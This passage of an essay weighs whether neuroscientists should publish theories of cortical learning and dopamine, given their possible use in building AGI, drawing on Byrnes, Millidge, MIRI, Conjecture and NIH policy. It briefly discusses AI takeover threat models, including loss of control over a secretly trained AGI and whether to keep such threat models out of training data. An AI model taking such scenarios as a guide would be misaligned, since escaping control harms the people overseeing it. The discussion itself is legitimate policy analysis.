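P(juice after bell) = P(bell before juice) × P(juice) / P(bell) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

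Dopamine, on this theory, marks events whose causes are worth learning. It does not carry the error δ.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two theories in mice. The mice first learned that water followed odor A 75 percent of the time. One group then also got extra water without warning, while another got the same extra water after a new odor, C. In both groups, half of all the water now came after odor A, so simply counting back from water to odor gives the same result for both. But mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in anticipation when they smelled odor A, and their dopamine response to the odor fell. Mice that smelled odor C before the extra water licked for odor A as much as before, and their dopamine response to odor A fell less.

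The error formula can explain the difference. No water has arrived yet when the mouse smells odor A, so r is 0 and δ is γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s′) is the value of the odor and V(s) is the value of the moment just before it. If γ is 1, the odor's value is 0.75, and the mouse expects nothing while it waits, δ is 0.75. If the mouse has instead learned that water may come at any moment, waiting might be worth 0.3, and δ is only 0.45.

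This works only if the theory makes the right assumption about how a mouse keeps track of the wait. Qian and colleagues found that two common versions fail. One gives the wait no value, so it predicts no change in either group. The other assumes the mouse times the wait perfectly, so it predicts a drop in both. The experiment counted against ANCCR, but it also ruled out two simple forms of the theory it supported.

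Namboodiri's laboratory replied in January 2026. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice treated odors A and C as partly the same because both came before water. If so, the extra water after odor C still followed a familiar kind of cue, which protected what the mice had learned about odor A. As evidence, they cite the other laboratory's data, in which mice learned about the second odor unusually fast. They concede that neither theory naturally accounts for this blending of cues.

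Jeong and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which mice learned that each of two tones brought sugar water half the time. For five days the mice heard only the first tone, without reward, and stopped responding to it. On later days they heard only the second tone, with its usual reward. According to one family of prediction-error theories, the mice should have kept the memory of the first tone, since they would treat the unrewarded days as a separate situation. According to ANCCR, every reward that came without the first tone should have weakened that memory. When the original rewards returned, the mice were slow to relearn the first tone, as ANCCR predicts.

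The same laboratory also challenged the idea that an animal learns a set amount from each trial. The learner in the earlier juice example closed a tenth of the gap on every trial, however long it waited between trials. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that mice with 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 pairings of tone and reward to learn, while mice with 600 seconds needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. A fixed learning rate cannot produce this result. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third account, in which learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come.

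Nobody has settled the dispute, but each side has found weaknesses that the other would have had little reason to look for. Some of these weaknesses matter for AI safety. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap, suggests working backwards from an animal's dopamine signals to its rewards. If dopamine carries something other than δ, the calculation gives the wrong rewards, and engineers might build those into an AI system. A safety team working from a private theory would have no rival laboratory looking for such a flaw. The benefit of open criticism is well documented here, but the harm to secret safety work is an inference, since outsiders rarely see its errors.

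### How secrecy affects judgment

In 2023 Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, argued from his own observations that AI safety researchers keep far too many ideas secret and overrate those ideas as a result. He accepts that some ideas should stay secret, such as a new technique that makes training 100 times as fast.

People rarely check an idea they think is dangerous. Finding out whether anyone has already tried it takes a long literature search, which seems pointless to someone who has decided not to use it. Testing the idea would also take time, and colleagues may disapprove because the test looks like capability research. Millidge writes that people often told him they had a very dangerous idea, but when he finally heard it, it had been in the machine learning literature for years, with mixed results.

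Millidge also warns against assuming that an idea is new because nobody has published it. Negative results are hard to publish, so an obvious idea may be missing from the literature because several doctoral students tried it and failed. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and he expects them to have tried most simple ideas already.

Secrecy can also give people status. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is bad without seeing it. Within an organization, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. Leaders can defend a decision by saying that the reasons are too dangerous to share, and a dishonest leader can use the same excuse to stop employees from telling each other what they know.

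All this is Millidge's testimony alone, and he gives no names or examples. In the forum discussion *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a reader sympathetic to his argument asked for some. The only specific answer came from a commenter who was not an insider. The commenter had heard that people at Conjecture thought of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers) and decided to keep it secret shortly before other researchers published it. If the story is true, it supports only part of Millidge's case, because the idea wasn't new for long, but it did work, and the people who thought it was powerful were right.

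A neuroscientist with a theory of the cortex has good reason to take Millidge's warning seriously. People have proposed such theories for decades, and most must be wrong because they contradict one another. She can search the literature without revealing her theory, but testing it is harder, and she would have to tell critics what it is to get their help.

One compromise is to show dangerous ideas only to a small group of trusted experts. Millidge objects that the group would have too much to review, and that most of the useful insights will come from people outside it. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk in 1905 and would have had nothing to build on if physics professors had circulated their work privately. Millidge adds that much of the progress in machine learning since 2012 has come from people who entered the field after that year.

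Some of his critics reply that a few fields do depend on one or two people, such as Claude Shannon, who showed in the 1940s that one quantity, measured in bits, describes how much information any channel can carry. One commenter argued that nobody else had been close to this. Another answered that engineers would soon have invented practical error-correction methods anyway, because digital computers had just created a need for them. If the cortex's learning rule is an insight like Shannon's, its discoverer loses less by working alone, and her silence might delay other people for longer. She would still have no way to know whether her theory was such an insight or one of the many promising theories that turn out to be false.

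### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge proposes that researchers should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence of four things:

1. It makes AI substantially more capable, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would.
2. It works in real machine learning systems at large scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
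4. It has no implications for safety and only adds capability.

Byrnes allows that these conditions might have helped where Millidge worked, but he rejects them as a general rule. He objects most clearly to the second, which his imaginary rocket fuel would fail because it wouldn't help an airplane. Although Byrnes does not say so, the same objection applies to the first, because a missing piece of a future system may not improve any current one.

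He doesn't directly dispute the third condition, but he cares less about whether an idea is already known than about who shares it, with whom and how. A famous researcher who explains an old idea well, or releases code that anyone can run, could do more harm than the person who first published the idea.

Byrnes would replace the fourth condition with the question of whether capability researchers will find and publish the idea before AGI anyway. If they will, he may prefer to wait even when the idea would help with safety.

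A theory of the brain could almost never meet the second condition. To show that a learning rule works at large scale, a neuroscientist would have to build a large system that uses it, and by then she would have done the capability research herself. Millidge's rule would therefore let her publish almost anything, which is reassuring only if Byrnes is wrong about the rocket. But Byrnes relies on researchers to judge their own ideas, and Millidge's anecdotal evidence suggests that people who keep their ideas secret judge them badly.

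### Collaborators, influence and recruits

A 2023 forum post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, argues that when many individuals withdraw from AI research or stop publishing, only the people who worry about the risk slow down. This objection does not apply to a government ban, which affects everyone, or to an agreement between companies, which affects all of its members.

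The post argues that withholding research directly hurts alignment work. Anyone who works out how to build a safe AGI will also learn something about how to build an AGI, so a researcher who avoids every topic that could help with capabilities may avoid the most promising ones. Any findings she withholds won't reach the engineers building the most advanced systems, and she may not even discuss them with other safety researchers.

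The best evidence for this last harm comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk and announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. The post quotes an insider who later thought MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec". MIRI had feared that if its staff talked to other alignment researchers, the staff's way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. The insider thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. The quote is evidence that one insider regretted the secrecy, but not of what sharing the ideas would have achieved.

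Researchers who withhold their work may also lose influence. When the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023, the first signatories were famous AI researchers. The post argues that the public listened to them because they had helped create the technology. If everyone who worried about AI had left the field years earlier, the remaining experts might all have agreed that there was no danger. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because they need publications to get grants, students and journalists' attention.

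The third loss the post describes is recruits. Its hypothetical example is students who worry about AI and decide against a doctorate because they would have to publish. A professor who sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that funds work on catastrophic risks, reportedly had a similar complaint about its biosecurity specialists and could not understand how they expected to solve a problem without discussing it. Nobody in these discussions counts how many students or allies secrecy has driven away, so the argument rests on plausible stories.

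In the comments, the post's author also offered psychological reasons why people might hold back too much. They may fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better. They may feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do. When a paper's effects are very uncertain, a frightened person may find the harmful ones easier to believe. Byrnes suggested another motive, the doctor's principle of first doing no harm.

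He found the post's tone annoying but agreed that almost all the costs it lists are real. He disagreed about what to do with them, because he thought a researcher has to weigh costs and benefits in each case. Publishing sometimes brings AGI much closer for a tiny gain in safety and sometimes does the reverse. He publishes some of his own work and withholds some. He finds these decisions stressful and writes, "I never know (and never will know) if I'm making the right decisions", but he still prefers deciding case by case to following a blanket rule.

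His reply also shows that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the secrecy is justified. He could not say whether MIRI had been too cautious, because he did not know what it was keeping secret. He wasn't even sure that the secret work was alignment research.

One participant in the discussion of Millidge's essay asked whether secrecy would delay capability research by more months than the precautions needed to maintain it would delay alignment research. The participant guessed that 10 to 100 times as many people worked on capabilities as on alignment. A common reply to Millidge is that this imbalance favors slow, private work, since the larger group would gain more from anything published. People who make this reply assume that the smaller group has ideas the larger one lacks, and Millidge says secrecy encourages that kind of belief.

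The immediate loss to most neuroscientists is smaller than the post suggests. A researcher who withholds one finding can still stay in the field, publish her other work and speak about AI risk. The losses grow if a whole laboratory, or everyone who shares her concern, routinely withholds findings.

### Patients

Withholding a theory of reward could also delay treatment for people with addiction, Parkinson's disease or depression. Addiction depends partly on what a person has learned about a drug and the things that go with it. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and people with depression often stop enjoying what they used to enjoy. Neither Millidge nor the 2023 post mentions patients.

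The dispute over dopamine has already produced an idea for treating addiction. In one common treatment, therapists show patients things they associate with the drug without giving them the drug. The craving fades but often comes back. According to ANCCR, this is because patients learn only that the drug has become rare, and still remember what used to come before it. To erase that memory, they would need to receive the drug without the usual cues.

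Jeong and colleagues tried this with mice that had learned to expect alcohol after a tone. One group then heard the tone without getting alcohol. Another did too, but also got alcohol at unpredictable times between tones. When alcohol began to follow the tone again, the first group quickly went back to licking in anticipation, while the second took much longer. The researchers also present preliminary data in which people who had received cocaine in a treatment setting, away from their usual cues, reported using less of it over the following year.

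The mouse experiment is real evidence, but the human data don't prove that a treatment works, and Jeong and colleagues call for controlled trials. They warn that patients might come to associate the drug with the clinic. Giving someone an addictive drug also raises ethical problems, so they tested another approach in mice. The mice relearned an old association more slowly when part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was briefly silenced each time a reward arrived. Doctors might one day get a similar effect with brain stimulation.

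This case adds to the drawbacks of following Byrnes's division between risky and safe findings. He thinks it is riskier to explain how the brain learns than to explain its innate drives. ANCCR is a theory of how the brain learns, and the idea for treating addiction came directly from it. Someone who published only on innate drives would have withheld the theory that led to that idea.

Other uses of published theories are at an earlier stage. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* applies theories of reward learning to behavior therapy for autism. Two of the older theories make opposite predictions about a child whom a therapist has rewarded very reliably for responding to a signal. One predicts that the child will then learn a new distinction involving that signal faster than if the rewards had been uncertain, and the other predicts slower learning. A therapist would want to know which is right,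 but the paper offers a hypothesis for others to test, not trial results.

The case for publishing theories openly is weaker in Parkinson's disease. In the 1960s, long before anyone linked dopamine to prediction errors, doctors were giving patients levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Better theories may still help with depression or with symptoms that levodopa doesn't relieve, but treatments that might come later are much weaker evidence for openness than treatments that already exist.

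As with AI, withholding a finding delays its medical use only until someone else publishes it. But clinical trials take years and cannot start until researchers have the idea, so withholding a finding for three years could delay an effective treatment by three years.

### Who ends up with the knowledge?

Secrecy may also give too much power to the few people who share the secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the progress of AI, argues this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something more powerful. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. If they misjudged the warnings, they could lose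 control of the system, and even if they kept control, they might have enough power to take over the government.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make companies race harder. He changed his mind because he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and because he had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough. He also doubts that secrecy would keep rivals from learning about the work. Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though it was hidden from Congress.

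One commenter replied that openness would not solve the problem, because whoever sets the system's goals will hold the power. If the company tells the government, that person may be the president. The commenter saw no existing way for humanity as a whole to choose those goals.

This argument is a forecast, and it gives less support for publishing theories of reward learning than it first seems to. Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal what their systems can do, explain why they think the systems are safe, and let thousands of outside researchers study them. A company could do all this without publishing its learning algorithm. He also does not want companies to release everything, and he would keep the trained models away from terrorists.

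A neuroscientist who tells nobody about her theory gives no company an advantage. If she shares it with one company's safety team, she risks giving that company an advantage, because she can't be sure the theory will stay with the team. If she publishes, every company can read it, but the largest will have the most chips to use it. Smaller developers and university scientists would at least know the theory too, and outsiders could check claims about the safety of systems built on it. If academics keep quiet while companies such as Flourish continue to look for the brain's core algorithm, the first people to understand it may be employees who are not free to discuss it.

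## What rules have AI safety researchers followed?

Byrnes has made a career of working on the safety of brain-like AGI, and his posts show most directly how someone worried about the risks of explaining the brain decides what to publish. Other AI safety researchers have written publication rules for an organization or the whole field, mostly with discoveries about AI programs in mind.

### What Byrnes publishes

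Byrnes stated his own rule in a comment on the first post of his introductory series. A reader with a background in computational neuroscience had asked whether certain neural networks counted as brain-like. Byrnes replied that such questions were mostly too detailed to matter for safety. He hoped "the gory details of the neocortical algorithm" would be the last thing people figured out about the brain, because they would help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe. He said he couldn't stop the many researchers working on them, but he could set a good example by discussing them "approximately as little as I can get away with". He admitted he had not always done so.

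In the same comment, he said he planned to write a lot about what a learning system gets rewarded or corrected for, and little about how it changes itself in response. His example was the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write. Programmers can train one by showing it correct answers or by rewarding it. He thinks this choice and the exact rule that produces the rewards matter a lot for safety, and that whether programmers use a neural Turing machine or some other network matters much less.

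The series mostly follows this rule. Byrnes first published its 15 posts in 2022, and six of them are about neuroscience. He argues in detail for dividing the brain into two subsystems. He tells readers to imagine a slot in an AGI's source code where programmers can put any reward function they like, and asks what the programmers should put there.

*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes his latest revisions. He added a defense of his claim that the desire for friendship or justice comes from the same parts of the brain as hunger, citing the discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, just as others control aggression. He also added an introduction to a simplified model that many readers had struggled to follow, because he wants people to understand the parts he does publish.

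When he writes about how the cortex learns, he gives little detail beyond the general type of algorithm. He thinks the brain uses a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. He told one reader that this type includes "a thousand different models". Naming it might point developers in a useful direction, but they have used model-based reinforcement learning for years, so the hint probably helps them little, while describing the variation would help much more.

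Outsiders can easily misread why Byrnes leaves something out. An earlier version of the first post listed abilities that brains have and popular AI methods seemed to lack, such as forming thoughts that combine an immediate action with long-term predictions and flexible plans. After a reader asked whether language models that reason step by step might already do this, Byrnes deleted the whole passage, saying that the claim would take work to pin down and wasn't very relevant to the post. Someone who noticed only the deletion might suspect that he had decided the list was dangerous.

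Byrnes decides what to publish case by case, and he expects never to know whether he has decided correctly. But even if he always judged well, someone with fewer worries could have the same idea and publish it.

### The least worried person decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people, acting alone, could do something that affects everyone.

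Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same part of the cortex's learning rule. Publishing it would do more harm than good, with a net value of −2 on some scale. The laboratories don't know this number, so each makes its own estimate and publishes if the estimate is above 0. Their estimates are −5, −4, −2, −1 and +2. The average is −2, the correct value, but the fifth laboratory publishes and makes the finding public even though the other four keep quiet.

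The problem gets worse as more people make the discovery. If each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the finding to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* laboratories publishes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five laboratories and 88 percent with twenty. If the five laboratories instead published only when a majority agreed, the chance of wrongly publishing would be less than 1 percent.

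Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide. Those who know about one another can hold a vote. Otherwise, each can at least be slower to act than her own estimate suggests.

Laboratories often won't know that others have made the same discovery, so they can't vote. Their mistakes will also be less independent than the example assumes, because neuroscientists read the same papers. If every laboratory would make exactly the same mistake, the chance of publication is 10 percent however many there are, and a vote doesn't lower it.

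The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group can block publication. Suppose publishing a finding would do more good than harm, but each of five people has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If all five have to agree to publish, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them blocks it.

### MIRI's closed research

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said MIRI would keep most of its results private. A result would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

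MIRI had been careful before then. In a passage Soares quotes, board member Anna Salamon recalls that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure a result called logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and she notes that it involved no practical engineering.

The research that MIRI made private in 2018 was more like a theory of the cortex. Part of it sought an alternative to gradient descent that would work on as wide a range of problems and be much easier to understand and control. A neuroscientist who worked out how the cortex learns might also have found a general alternative to gradient descent, though perhaps not one that is easy to control.

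Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance whether MIRI's results would make AI more capable, and he gave two examples of how things might go. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This protects against rounding errors but doesn't make any calculation faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to share. Probability theory, on the other hand, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't itself recognize a cat in a photograph and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares thought that a good theory of alignment could turn out like either example, and that it might take years to find out which.

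He also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Many of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, because working out the risks of each one took so much effort. Researchers reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only if somebody wanted to release it. The evidence is the researchers' own impressions, but the policy would avoid one of the problems that Beren Millidge later described, in which people never examine an idea because they fear it.

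His remaining argument was that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's early ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Explaining half-formed ideas also takes time, and MIRI was in a hurry.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved their money. Outside researchers with the same interests would lose a collaborator. He also recognized that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

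Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organization to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful, if only because it would show other AI researchers what happens when an organization does this.

Two years later MIRI reported some of the results in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It had moved too slowly, and he didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments.

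In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally said that a research push from 2020 and 2021, probably the end of the same project, "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee still thought it had been the right bet.

This outcome doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake. Most ambitious research fails, and MIRI might have failed just as badly if it had published its work. If the ideas were worthless, hiding them did little harm to other researchers, but it also did nothing to delay AGI. The clearest loss is that outsiders can't help answer Soares's question about why the project failed, and someone who tries to build an alternative to gradient descent today may repeat MIRI's mistakes.

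In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and felt financially secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. The difficulty Soares had predicted appeared later, when a commenter asked MIRI for a list of its projects and their costs, leaving out any that were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no complete list. As with the passage Byrnes deleted, people who know that an organization keeps some things secret for safety may assume that anything missing was left out for that reason.

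### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture, the AI safety company where Millidge once worked, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. It grew out of experience at EleutherAI, an open online research group where people had found it hard to keep risky ideas from spreading. Byrnes and others commented on a draft.

Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list, which can include people outside the company, may know about a secret project. Employees may share a private project with members of named groups, such as the staff of another safety organization. They may discuss a public project with anyone, though the company asks them to use discretion.

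The infohazard coordinator runs the system and has access to every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, held this role when the policy was published. At the start of a project, the coordinator and the project's leader choose its label by discussing what the project covers, what already exists in writing and who needs to know. Any employee can ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. A new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret.

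It is harder to make a project more open than to make it less open:

| Change of label | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator, and usually the project's leader |

The company had not yet chosen the trusted outsiders, but it was considering well-known alignment researchers such as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. To add someone to a secret project, a member talks to the project's leader and then tells the other members. The coordinator decides if anyone objects, and can refuse even if nobody does.

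These rules protect against the unilateralist's curse, since no single employee can decide to publish. But they also let any one member of a project keep a useful result private, and even if every member agrees to publish, outsiders have to approve it as well. Conjecture accepted this because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

The company limited access so strictly because secrets get harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. If only three people know, at 95 percent each, it is 86 percent. The policy asks employees not to make exceptions for romantic partners, because then everyone on a project would have to consider whether everyone else's partner was trustworthy.

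Under the policy, the company would fire anyone who leaked a secret on purpose. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless the coordinator was the suspect, in which case another executive would decide. The company would treat honest mistakes more gently so that people would report them.

Conjecture's examples of likely infohazards include any specific new theory that leads to a faster way of training networks. A theory of how the cortex learns could easily qualify, but a theory of how the hypothalamus makes people feel guilty probably would not. The company would also hide its interest in an already public technique, because showing interest might draw other developers' attention to it. Under this rule, an employee would have to be careful about praising an overlooked neuroscience paper on learning.

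Some parts of the policy conflict. Employees should be honest about having secrets if someone asks them directly, but they should also avoid suggesting that secrets exist. The policy states that access to a secret is not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer may know things a senior one doesn't. Millidge's later criticism suggests that a written rule alone can't easily keep access to secrets from becoming a sign of status.

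A university laboratory could copy the labels and the lists of names. It would struggle to keep work secret by default, since students and young researchers need publications to find their next job. It would also have to find outside reviewers who understand both the brain and AI.

### Rules for the whole field

A policy like Conjecture's applies only to people who work with the company. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, called for AI safety researchers to develop a policy on dangerous information, or infohazards. She commented on Conjecture's draft in 2022. Conjecture noted that by then people had written a great deal about infohazards but had rarely produced rules that anyone could follow.

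In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, proposed that people keep an idea private if the person who told them about it considers it dangerous, even if they disagree. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* notes that alignment researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous, so one of them may confide an idea that worries her to a colleague who finds it trivial or absurd. Ruthenis thinks the colleague should keep it to himself because nobody knows which of them is right. If he felt free to write a post explaining why the idea doesn't matter, worried people would learn not to confide in him.

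Without an exception, the rule would let anyone stop others from discussing a subject as ordinary as birds by claiming it was a dangerous secret. Ruthenis therefore lets people discuss anything they already knew or later discover for themselves.

A reader objected that the rule seemed to give anybody a veto. If Alice explained her research to someone, and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, the listener would have to stay silent. The reader thought this would be a terrible policy, since some people consider almost everything about AI dangerous. Ruthenis answered that only the person who shared the information, in this case Alice, gets to decide whether the listener should keep quiet.

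A later comment states the rule more exactly. Someone who learns something from a person who thinks it is dangerous must not tell anyone else until the time they would have learned it anyway. Suppose a neuroscientist tells a colleague how she thinks the cortex learns, and she considers the idea dangerous. If he would have worked it out himself in two years, he must keep it secret for two years, or for only a week if he would have known it by then.

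In practice he can only guess how long he would have taken, and once he knows the answer, it will probably seem more obvious than it was. Ruthenis points out that the idea might also influence his research without his noticing. He could then rediscover it, believe he had found it independently, and feel free to publish it. He could even use it to build a more capable AI system without telling anyone.

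Even with these weaknesses, the rule would make it easier for the neuroscientist to get criticism before deciding whether to publish. One reader noted that it is close to the ordinary rule about keeping secrets. Ruthenis thought it worth stating because people treat a dangerous fact differently from a personal secret. If they conclude that the fact isn't dangerous, they may think they no longer need permission to share it.

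In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, went much further, arguing that people should stop publishing nearly all ideas and results about AI and share them only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. She thought a result should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and that such results are very rare because capabilities work has far more people and money. She wanted to keep much of interpretability research private too, though others consider it safety work.

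Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public. Few people pay attention to everything they could read, so someone who brings up a public idea can still spread it further. She acknowledged that there was no good system for sharing research privately. She suggested that, until there was one, people keep their ideas to themselves, or stop thinking about AI if they found that too difficult.

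Most of the replies Leake received were critical. One reader said that a society's best thinkers cannot do their best work "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". Another thought Leake greatly overestimated how easily a good idea spreads. This reader argued that most AI papers contribute nothing, that every researcher already has a favorite approach, and that people without a strong reputation find it very hard to convince others. On this view, high-level ideas are easy to come up with, and the value lies in knowing which of them are correct.

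A third critic imagined a field with ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally good. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about 10 percent. But if they all stopped publishing, and this made safety research half as fast, safety would lose far more than capabilities research could have gained from their papers.

Leake replied that safety research can advance capabilities more than its size suggests. She gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop and which OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into a very useful product. Her critic doubted that this had sped up progress much.

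The arithmetic is convincing for ordinary papers, where each researcher's work is a small share of the total, but much less so for a rare discovery. If the cortex's learning rule is what AI lacks, one neuroscientist could do more for capabilities than thousands of engineers, and the ten-to-one ratio would not matter. If it isn't, developers will never read her paper. Leake's critics have shown that most researchers should expect the second outcome, but someone with strong evidence for her theory can't rely on the average.

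When criticized, Leake said she mainly wanted people to think harder before publishing. A reader asked what they could safely share, and she named research on what goals an AI should have, rather than on how to make an AI adopt them. She warned that even this research could do harm if an irresponsible company used it. Her distinction resembles Byrnes's preference for explaining reward functions over learning algorithms, although she wasn't discussing the brain.

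### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Judging by his 2026 revision, Byrnes still follows his own rule.

MIRI now gives research a lower priority than it did in 2018. In a strategy update from early 2024, MIRI said that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down, and that it would put policy and public communication first. It still planned some research and wanted to expand its research team, partly "to communicate better about our results". MIRI was responding to faster AI progress and growing public concern, and did not present the change as a judgment about secrecy. Still, an organization that wants to persuade governments has to explain itself in public, and Soares had chosen secrecy when MIRI was deliberately leaving outreach to others.

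No one can enforce Ruthenis and Leake's proposals, since they were posts on a public forum. The proposals may still influence what individuals say, but it is hard to measure how often people decide not to write something. Commercial secrecy is easier to see. Companies such as Google DeepMind have made it harder for their researchers to publish, which they can do for commercial reasons without agreeing with Leake about the danger.

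*Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses the related proposal that people who think of a new way for AI to cause harm should avoid describing it online, because developers train their models on public text. They would instead tell only the people best placed to respond. According to the post, the drawbacks are that researchers outside the main organizations would know less about the risks those organizations take most seriously, and that everyone would lose the corrections that come from open discussion.

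A journal article about the cortex could become training data in the same way, even if no engineer ever read it. Obscurity therefore offers less protection than it did when Byrnes wrote his comment. A neuroscientist worried about this would have to share her theory privately to keep it out of training data, which would make it harder for other neuroscientists to find.

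## What rules do neuroscience journals, funders and AI conferences apply?

AI safety researchers wrote their rules for themselves. A neuroscientist at a university also has to satisfy her funder, her journal and, if she submits to an AI conference, its reviewers. Funders, journals and conferences mostly encourage openness, but they don't require her to publish a theory she would rather keep to herself, and they have no rule for theories that might speed up AI.

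### Free access to articles

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the country's main public funder of medical research, including brain research. Its current rule on access to articles took effect on July 1, 2025. When a journal accepts an article that NIH money helped pay for, the authors must send the accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, a free online archive. The archive makes the manuscript public on the day the journal publishes the article, according to NIH's *Public Access Policy Details*. Under the previous rule, from 2008, authors could delay the free copy by up to 12 months.

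Anyone with a subscription could read the journal during the old delay, so ending it probably makes little difference to a large AI company. The archive's format may matter more. *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) explains that the archive offers articles in a machine-readable form, partly so that people can search and analyze large numbers of them automatically. This also makes it easier to use a paper on the cortex as training data for a language model.

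NIH had planned to start the new rule at the end of 2025 but brought it forward by six months (NIH, 2025). Lyric Jorgenson, its associate director for science policy, wrote that whether the agency is funding basic work on a worm's brain or a cancer trial, "the public is entitled to have access to these findings as quickly as possible." She expected faster access to stimulate new ideas and collaborations. People who worry that a theory of learning will speed up AI fear the same effect in another field.

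The rule applies only once a journal has accepted an article. It doesn't cover preprints, book chapters or dissertations, according to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *NIH Public Access Policy*. A researcher who keeps her theory to herself, or shows it only to a few colleagues, therefore breaks no rule about access. If she publishes it in a journal, the duty to provide a free copy has no end date, so it still applies after her grant ends.

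In practice she may have to decide earlier than that. Theorists often post a preprint, an article that no journal has reviewed yet, months before the journal version appears, though NIH's access rule doesn't require them to. Readers can copy a preprint as soon as it is online, so an author who has posted one and starts to worry during journal review is too late to withhold the work.

### Data that can reveal a theory

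NIH also has rules about data, which are harder to avoid by not publishing. Anyone who applies for funding for research that will generate scientific data must submit a plan for sharing it. Since May 2026 the plan has been a short form (NIH, 2026). Applicants state whether they will share as much of the data as is appropriate. They also state whether they will share the data behind an article by the time it is published, and the data behind unpublished findings by the end of the funding period.

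Suppose a researcher uses NIH money to record dopamine neurons in mice as they learn, and the recordings give her an idea about how the cortex changes its connections. She can keep the idea to herself, but her data-sharing plan covers the recordings. Once they are public, another laboratory could notice the same pattern, so her silence might delay the theory by much less than she expects.

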